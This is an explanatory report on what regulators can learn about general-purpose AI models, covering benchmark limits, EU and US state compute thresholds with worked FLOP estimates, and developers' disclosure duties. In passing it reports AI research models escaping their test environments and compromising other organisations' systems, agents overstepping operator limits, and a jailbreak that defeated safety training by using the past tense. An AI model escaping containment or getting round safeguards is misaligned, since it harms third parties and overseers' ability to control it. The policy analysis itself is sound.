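# What regulators can know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI

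## What would a regulator need to know, and why is it hard to find out?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks competently and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Such models write software, summarise contracts, answer medical questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help a criminal break into a network, and governments worry that these abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023 the European Union, California, New York and the United Kingdom have therefore passed laws or set up public bodies to oversee the most capable models. The officials who do this work did not build the models, often cannot inspect their inner workings, and can test them only in part.

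The computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz described this difficulty in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial published in *Science* in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that some of their research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but objected that nobody outside them could have discovered the events, reproduced them or verified the account. Discovery requires some sign that anything happened, reproduction requires the model and the test environment, and verification requires the company's records.

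### What there is to find out

A *capability* is something a model can do, and a *propensity* is a way it tends to behave. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts or limiting who may use it. *Risk* here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. It depends on capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but also on people and conditions independent of the model.

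A regulator then has four things to establish:

- which models exist, including any that a company uses only in-house;
- what those models can do;
- what they tend to do;
- what harm follows when people use them, or when the models act with little supervision.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research by more than 100 experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so a list of products on sale is an incomplete list of models. A good capability score also doesn't show how a model behaves. The report cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving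 unsafe medical advice, but their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) stayed close to those of their more reliable counterparts. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen causes an outbreak only if somebody with the intention, skill and materials gets past the safeguards, so the risk also depends on controls on laboratory supplies.

### Why the methods for cars and drugs fit badly

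Governments have long experience of approving dangerous products. A medicines agency licenses a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, and a new car has to protect its passengers in a crash at a stated speed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests behind such approvals are informative because each rests on a causal theory that connects the few tested cases to the many untested ones.

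For cars, their simplified example is Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration (F = m × a). A slower crash means a gentler deceleration and so a smaller force, which is why a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at 30 km/h. For drugs, their example is weight-based dosing, which multiplies a fixed amount per kilogram by the patient's weight. How trial patients of a given weight responded then gives a fair idea of how future patients of about that weight will respond.

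No comparable formula links one answer of a language model to the next. The model computes its output from billions of numerical weights, which training has adjusted to exploit any statistical pattern that helps. Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary talking toy. A regulator writes six test requests, three of them dangerous, and the toy refuses exactly those three. But the dangerous requests all contain the word "help" and the safe ones don't, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. It passes the test and later gives bomb-making instructions to a child who phrases the question differently.

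Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. That is probably too strong. Agencies have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, and Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that regulated drugs have side effects for unknown reasons. Drug trials work largely because the trial patients resemble the people who will take the drug, and the drug stays the same molecule. Neither condition holds for a general-purpose model, which seems to better explain why the same approach to testing doesn't suit it. Nobody can list the model's uses in advance, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. Some users also deliberately search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, a problem with no equivalent in car crashes.

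Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing general-purpose models with older, task-specific AI, such as a program that scores loan applications. The loan program has one job and a limited range of inputs, so an evaluator knows what to measure and can design a test that covers the range. The evaluator holds back some past cases with known outcomes and counts how many the program gets right. A second evaluator with the same inputs and the same measure can repeat the result. A language model has no job in this sense, because developers first train it to predict missing words in a very large body of text. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues judge that the connection between these scores and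 performance on a real task is often quite tenuous.

The product also keeps changing after release. A user can change what a model does by rewording a prompt. A business can connect it to tools, such as a web browser, or train it further on its own data. Wang and colleagues note that the business can do this further training without knowing how the original model was made, and without the original developer knowing about it. A model can also be given more computing power for each answer, which engineers call inference-time scaling. Bengio and colleagues observe that this raises capability without more training, and that it may undermine rules that pick out models by the computing power used to train them. A test result therefore describes a model with particular tools, instructions and computing power, a limitation that has no real equivalent in drug trials.

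Wang and colleagues conclude that law should aim at uses and their effects more than at models. This makes good sense for hiring or lending, where sector-specific rules already exist and an official can examine a specific decision. It helps much less with the incidents in Holz's editorial, which involved research models. The damage there came from testing, so there was no customer use for a regulator to examine. Some oversight of the model itself, and of the company's conduct before release, therefore seems necessary.

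### Why nobody can read capabilities off the design

Nobody can work out from a large AI model's design what it will be able to do, the way an engineer can estimate from a bridge's drawings how much load it will bear. *Unexpected capabilities*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, describes models as "grown, not built". Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the training method, then have to observe the trained model to find out what it can do.

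Developers sometimes discover a model's abilities late. According to CFG, larger versions of a model mostly improve gradually across the board, but occasionally an ability appears or sharpens abruptly, such as answering questions in Farsi or doing complex arithmetic. After release, users can also come across behaviour the developer didn't know about. In an old and harmless case, two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and received a definition of the word "distribute".

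A regulator who obtained a model's weights, or even its full training records, would still have to test the model to find out how it behaves. An essay from Helmholtz, the German association of research centres, says that a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, and that deducing the behaviour from the weights alone is extremely difficult, if it is possible at all. Researchers have techniques for looking inside models, known as interpretability, but Bengio and colleagues report that these require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when misused.

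It is easier to show by testing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. CFG gives the example of lying. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, that is strong evidence that it can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Stanovsky and colleagues suggest that regulators seem unaware of the underlying problem, which is unfair to at least one public body. CFG quotes the UK's institute as acknowledging that evaluations alone are not sufficient and as declining to designate any system "safe".

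### Three causes of ignorance

Bengio and colleagues sort policymakers' difficulties into gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. For the narrower question of what a regulator can know, it helps to separate three causes of difficulty, because they call for different remedies: private information, immature science, and a lack of access or staff.

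*Private information* is what the developer knows and the regulator does not. Developers know which data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so an official who knew what the data contained would have a better idea of what to look for. Companies usually disclose little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the reasons are legitimate, such as intellectual property and security, but add that secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of developers' claims, starts by accepting that much of this secrecy is legitimate. It therefore argues that publication alone cannot close the gap and that someone with expertise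 has to see the confidential material.

*Immature science* covers what nobody, including the developer, knows. Aircraft makers and companies in other mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet offer a robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues give the example of researchers who got past models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests into the past tense. A disclosure duty would not have produced a list of such weaknesses beforehand, because no such list existed.

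*Missing access or staff* is the cause when the knowledge is obtainable but the public body cannot get it. According to figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year. Independent scientists cannot repeat work on that scale to check a developer's account. The American government's centre for testing such models receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

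Holz's case is mostly a problem of private information and missing access. The companies evidently knew enough to describe what had happened, but outsiders had neither the records nor the models. A duty to report, backed by a right to inspect, would help a lot in such cases. It would do little to answer questions such as whether a model has a dangerous ability that no test has yet revealed, because even a fully candid developer would not know.

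Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never bought the product. Companies therefore have weaker reasons to produce the evidence than the public has to want it. The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed. In February 2026 they thought that new rules on transparency and incident reporting might ease the shortage of evidence, but that the rules were too recent for anyone to tell.

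### Who regulates, and with what powers

Only some public bodies in this field can compel developers to do anything. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models in the European Union under the EU AI Act. The Act calls developers "providers" and gives them additional duties for models with *systemic risk*, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines.

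Under their frontier AI laws, California and New York depend mainly on what developers tell them. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. New York's attorney general will enforce the act.

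The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests leading models before release and has a strong technical reputation, but it is not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A clause the government tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 may change this. It would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). About a month later, the parliamentary inquiry *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) still counted the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a separate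 regulator with legal powers, and would leave the institute to supply technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

The government has moved faster on funding than on legislation. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the October budget plans included an additional £120 million for the institute. The government still asks companies for cooperation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street release from about the start of December 2026, the Prime Minister asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

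The British institute's American counterpart, until recently the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still within the Commerce Department. The Associated Press (AP) reported in November 2026 that CAISSI's budget was about one-eighth of the British institute's and that it had stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April and his replacement a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that reporting to the White House could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

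CAISSI still issues guidance. On 16 October 2026, it and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) oversteps the limits its operator set during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

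## How do regulators learn which models to watch?

Developers publish far more models than any public body could examine, and most need little attention. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have tried to identify the few that need more by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability because a model trained with more of it can generally do more, and because a company can work out the total before training begins.

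### The European procedure

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds to classify models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is exempt however much compute it took, because its task is narrow. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the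 Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The higher figure dates from a time when few companies could reach it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training at that level cost tens of millions of euros.

The process starts with the developer, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well ahead of a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the run starts, and to notify at that point if the estimate is above 10²⁵. A developer with a lower estimate has to keep counting during training and for the rest of the model's life. In the notification, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits (2.3 × 10²⁵, for example)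 and explains how it reached that figure.

A developer that thinks the presumption is wrong can contest it in the same notification, but the developer bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and training techniques. Developers can't rebut the presumption by citing good safeguards. The Commission considers a model with high-impact capabilities to pose systemic risk even with strong safeguards, which are part of how the developer should manage that risk. The extra duties continue to apply while officials consider the case. If they accept the arguments, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision, and the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

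The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, because the definition refers to the most advanced models of the day. A model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a better case for exemption now than it would have had in 2024. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. This seems a fair description of the legal category, although a fixed list of dangerous capabilities would also have become outdated.

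The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission has said in preliminary guidance that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. The developer's extra duties start when it learns of the designation, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model when the developer failed to give a required notification. In that case the duties run from the moment the model met the condition for notification, and the Commission can fine the developer.

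Officials can designate a model on their own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most members are academics, and all members serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The page also records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which models escaped control.

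The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change this procedure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52, which contain the threshold and the steps above. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models also stayed the same, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold may still change, because the European Commission's guide for developers, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, describes it as under review, and the Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament.

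Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It sets no date for publishing the first list. Even a complete list would omit models whose developers had successfully rebutted the presumption, so it would show the public less than the Commission knows.

### Calculating the number

Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. The guidelines give a rule of thumb for dense language models, which use all of their parameters (the adjustable numerical weights) on every piece of text:

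C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model sees in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and passing back through the model to work out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

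Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion training tokens, so:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This total is nearly four times the EU threshold. Meta published the same figure, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes it to the Austrian regulator RTR.

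DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is less straightforward. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that routes each token through only a small part of the model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

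DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold amount of training compute and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, but it beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. That would be wrong, because the model doesn't use most of those parameters to process a given token, but an official has to know the architecture to notice the error.

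The second method in the guidelines starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. One of the Commission's worked examples uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the closely related H100 and assumes 50% utilisation. These values give about 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, one and a half times the first estimate, probably because 50% is too high for that training run. Both results are well below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the difference doesn't matter here. It would matter for a model close to the threshold, because a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure is just above 10²⁵ and still be within the permitted margin of error.

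Developers also have to decide which computation to count. The European Commission wants the cumulative total, including computation for later fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Computation for safety tests does not count, nor does computation for failed experiments whose only benefit was what the engineers learned.

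### Is compute a good filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends training compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability, and developers can estimate it before training and report it as a single figure that outsiders can check against the hardware used. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and then to rely on evaluations, rather than compute, to determine which safeguards a model needs.

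The best of these arguments is probably that a regulator can get a compute estimate months before there is a model to test on benchmarks. The argument that outsiders can check the estimate is weaker than it seems, because they need the developer's records to do so. Still, a dispute over a factor of two matters only for models near the threshold.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. At the time, she led the research laboratory of Cohere, which develops language models. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones because of better data and training methods, and some techniques improve a model's performance without adding much to its training compute. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field develops, and an index that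 combines compute with other measures.

DeepSeek-V3 supports Hooker's argument, because under the 10²⁵ rule regulators would have presumed the weaker of the two models to be the dangerous one. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy and has looked for alternatives. From September 2024 to June 2025, a pool of experts worked on ways to categorise models, and their work informed the guidelines, according to a notice from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025). Designation could have covered a conspicuous model such as DeepSeek-V3, which European officials would easily have noticed because anyone could download and test it.

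#### Newer models with less compute

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which was released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have put more effort into *post-training*, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Reinforcement learning at this stage can greatly improve a model's reasoning. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because a company would return to larger training runs once it had exhausted the easy gains from post-training.

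This makes compute less useful for ranking models, but it is less of a problem for a low threshold. Both models were probably above 10²⁵, so the European presumption would have covered both. Such a shift is more likely to affect which models fall under a threshold of 10²⁶, which California and New York use. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's compute, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether it exceeds 10²⁶.

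#### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent". The student gains much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the training compute. The European guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent from the student's total.

Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A parent model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens privately. Generation uses only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, no matter how capable the parent was.

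The exclusion is understandable, because without it a large model's compute would count toward the total of every small model derived from it, including many that pose no danger. But it makes the compute figure least informative when a company has found a way to copy a large model using little compute.

#### Computation at the time of use

The formula also leaves out inference-time scaling, the use of extra computing power for each answer. A model's training compute is the same whether a customer uses it for instant replies or for an agent that works on a problem for hours. To account for this difference, a regulator would have to rely on designation, whose criteria include autonomy and tools, and would need evidence about how the model performs in use.

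#### Models that keep learning

Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends. They can keep notes about a user, but their weights stay the same. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) asks what would happen to regulation if models updated their weights through everyday use. As of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could learn continually as a brain does, although the coding company Cursor was updating one of its models several times a day.

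A figure calculated before release would then be a less reliable sign of what a model can do. Each user's copy would develop differently, so there would be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that passes an audit of whether it can help with biological weapons, then gradually gains that ability through work in a pharmaceutical company. He adds that the usual alternative, regulating the developer's conduct instead of the model, would also work less well, because control would pass from the developer to users who know much less about the technology.

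The European rules partly account for continual learning. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run until it is no longer used, and the developer must add any later training to the total. Training by others is harder to track. According to the Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which no laboratory or insurance office would approach through daily use. The rule sensibly protects the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but it would miss a small adjustment with a large effect. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that continual learning may amount to no more than a better memory, in which case little of this would matter.

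### Compute, revenue and registration in the American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. Llama 3.1 405B would be presumed risky under the European rules but fall below the threshold in both states. Developers that meet the compute threshold count as "large frontier developers" if their annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Only these large developers have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their in-house use of models.

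| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | above 10²⁶ FLOP | above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test | none | above $500 million, for the fuller duties | above $500 million, for the fuller duties |
| How the authority learns of it | developer notifies each model | no register of developers | large developers register every two years |
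| Designation below the compute threshold | yes | no | no |

Revenue is easier to check than compute and gives some idea of how much paperwork a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no product on sale, and so almost no revenue, could train a very large model. California would still treat it as a frontier developer, but with lighter duties, and would not require a safety framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk.

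New York's and California's rules differ mainly in registration. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California has no equivalent requirement and assumes that its own officials will identify the companies.

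### Asking a company nobody knows to ask

A regulator usually establishes first that a company falls under its jurisdiction, then demands information, then checks compliance. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for AI. Whether a company is covered depends on its training compute and on the capabilities and purpose of its models. A regulator often has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the company is covered.

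Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights on request, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. It could learn about a released model from users, journalists and competitors, but they wouldn't see a model that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper think a company could run such a model for years without the department finding out, unless an employee disclosed it.

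Regulators can learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models, because a registered developer doesn't have to list the systems it runs internally or state how capable they are. California has no register, but this probably does little harm for now. Few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations and also earn more than $500 million a year, and a competent official could name most of them from the business press. The gap would matter more if training at that scale became cheap enough for little-known companies.

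The European duty to notify each model is the most direct way for regulators to learn which models to watch, provided that developers obey it. When developers don't, the AI Office relies on other people to report them. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel through which businesses that build on a model can report its developer.

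According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent formal information requests on 29 August 2026 to more than 30 developers that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Those developers were comparatively easy to find, because their models were on the market and anyone could see that the summaries were missing. A developer that fails to notify the office of a model still in training is harder to find, because outsiders cannot see the omission.

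## What must developers disclose, and how much does it reveal?

Once officials know which models to watch, they learn about them mostly from documents that the developers write. Some of these documents contain facts an outsider could check, such as a score on a known test, while others give little more than the company's conclusion that a risk is acceptable. How much officials learn depends on which kind of document the law requires and on what happens to a company that writes something false.

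### The European documents

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for the authorities and to tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Under Annex XI of the Act, every provider's technical documentation must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method and main design choices, the origin and selection of its data, its training compute and its energy use. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also describe its evaluation methods and results and any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must keep the documentation up to date, but they send it to the AI Office or a national authority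 only on request, so at any given time officials hold far less information than they are entitled to.

The public sees mainly the training-data summary. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) describes the summary's three-section form, where developers explain in prose what types of content they used, where it came from and how they collected it. A developer that continues training after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. A business that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. The form mainly helps copyright holders and privacy authorities. A safety official probably learns little from it about details such as which biology papers the developer filtered out.

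Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and a data summary, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The article gives little detail on the form of the paperwork. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and other groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other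 way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories produce up to three documents. The *Model Documentation Form* sets out the Annex XI items in a standard layout and marks which are for the authorities and which are for businesses that build on the model. Those businesses can generally expect an answer within 14 days of asking, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The other two are only for models with systemic risk. A *Safety and Security Framework* explains how the company will assess and manage severe risks across all its models, and gives the capability levels at which it would add safeguards. A *Safety and Security Model Report* applies that framework to one model.

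The model report is the most useful of the three to a regulator. In it, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company must send the report by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish up to 15 business days later. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

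### The state documents

California's SB 53 relies much more on publication. A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A smaller frontier developer publishes only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

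The third Californian document is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a developer's models in-house. Large developers normally send it to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. New York's amended RAISE Act requires much the same documents from January 2027, and the confidential summaries go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

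| Document | Who receives it | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | on request | facts about design, data and compute; test results if the model has systemic risk |
| EU information for businesses | companies building on the model | on request, generally within 14 days | capabilities and limits |
| EU training-data summary | the public | at release, then updates | a description, without the data |
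| EU safety framework (under the code) | AI Office | within five business days of adoption | procedures and risk levels |
| EU model report (under the code) | AI Office | by release | reasoning, results and samples of inputs and outputs |
| State safety framework | the public | yearly review; material changes within 30 days | procedures and risk levels |
| State transparency report | the public | at or before release | summarised results and conclusions |
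| State summary on in-house use | a state office, in confidence | normally every three months | summarised conclusions |

California officials therefore read mostly what the public can read. Because this material is public, independent scientists can look for mistakes that a small state office would miss, but neither group sees the underlying data. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. In California, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

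### When silence is bad news

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what sellers reveal about products that only they understand. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) found that sellers will reveal nearly everything, even without a duty to do so, if buyers can check their claims and lying is punished.

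Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where higher is safer. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each developer has the average score, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The average of the silent three is then 40, so the developer with 60 also gains by publishing. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

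The argument depends on several conditions that often don't hold for AI developers. Publishing must do the company little harm, but details of a test can help attackers or competitors. Readers must also know that the company has the information. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that unravelling stops when readers can't tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that has no result. An AI developer may therefore prefer not to run a worrying test at all. This is a good reason for a law to require evaluation as well as disclosure, as Article 55 does, because a company that had to run the test can't plausibly claim to have no result. Finally, readers must be suspicious enough of silence. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, participants who received no information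 often guessed too favourably about what the other side was hiding.

#### Claims that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel examined the opposite case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where the informed side can say anything without penalty and the other side can't verify it. Some information still gets through if the two sides' interests are close enough, but it is imprecise.

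Suppose a model's true safety lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the value. The regulator wants restrictions that fit the true value, while the developer wants the model treated as if it were 0.1 safer than it is. The regulator can't rely on a precise report, because it knows every developer would exaggerate. The most the developer can credibly convey is whether the value is below or above 0.3. The regulator then treats a "low" model as 0.15 and a "high" model as 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants it treated as 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Developers with models below 0.3 do better with the low message and those with models above 0.3 do better with the high one, so none of them gains by lying.

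With a smaller conflict of interest, the developer can credibly distinguish more than two ranges. Once the conflict reaches 0.25, no message is credible. In this simple model, the same is true if the developer wants to appear as safe as possible regardless of the truth, as some companies probably do shortly before a launch.

Developers' reports on their models contain both kinds of statement:

| Typical statement | Who could check it |
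|---|---|
| The model scored 59% on a named benchmark in a stated format | anyone with access to the model and the questions |
| The model scored below the company's threshold on a private set of questions | someone who can see the questions and the answers |
| Safeguards were switched off during the test | someone with the company's test records |
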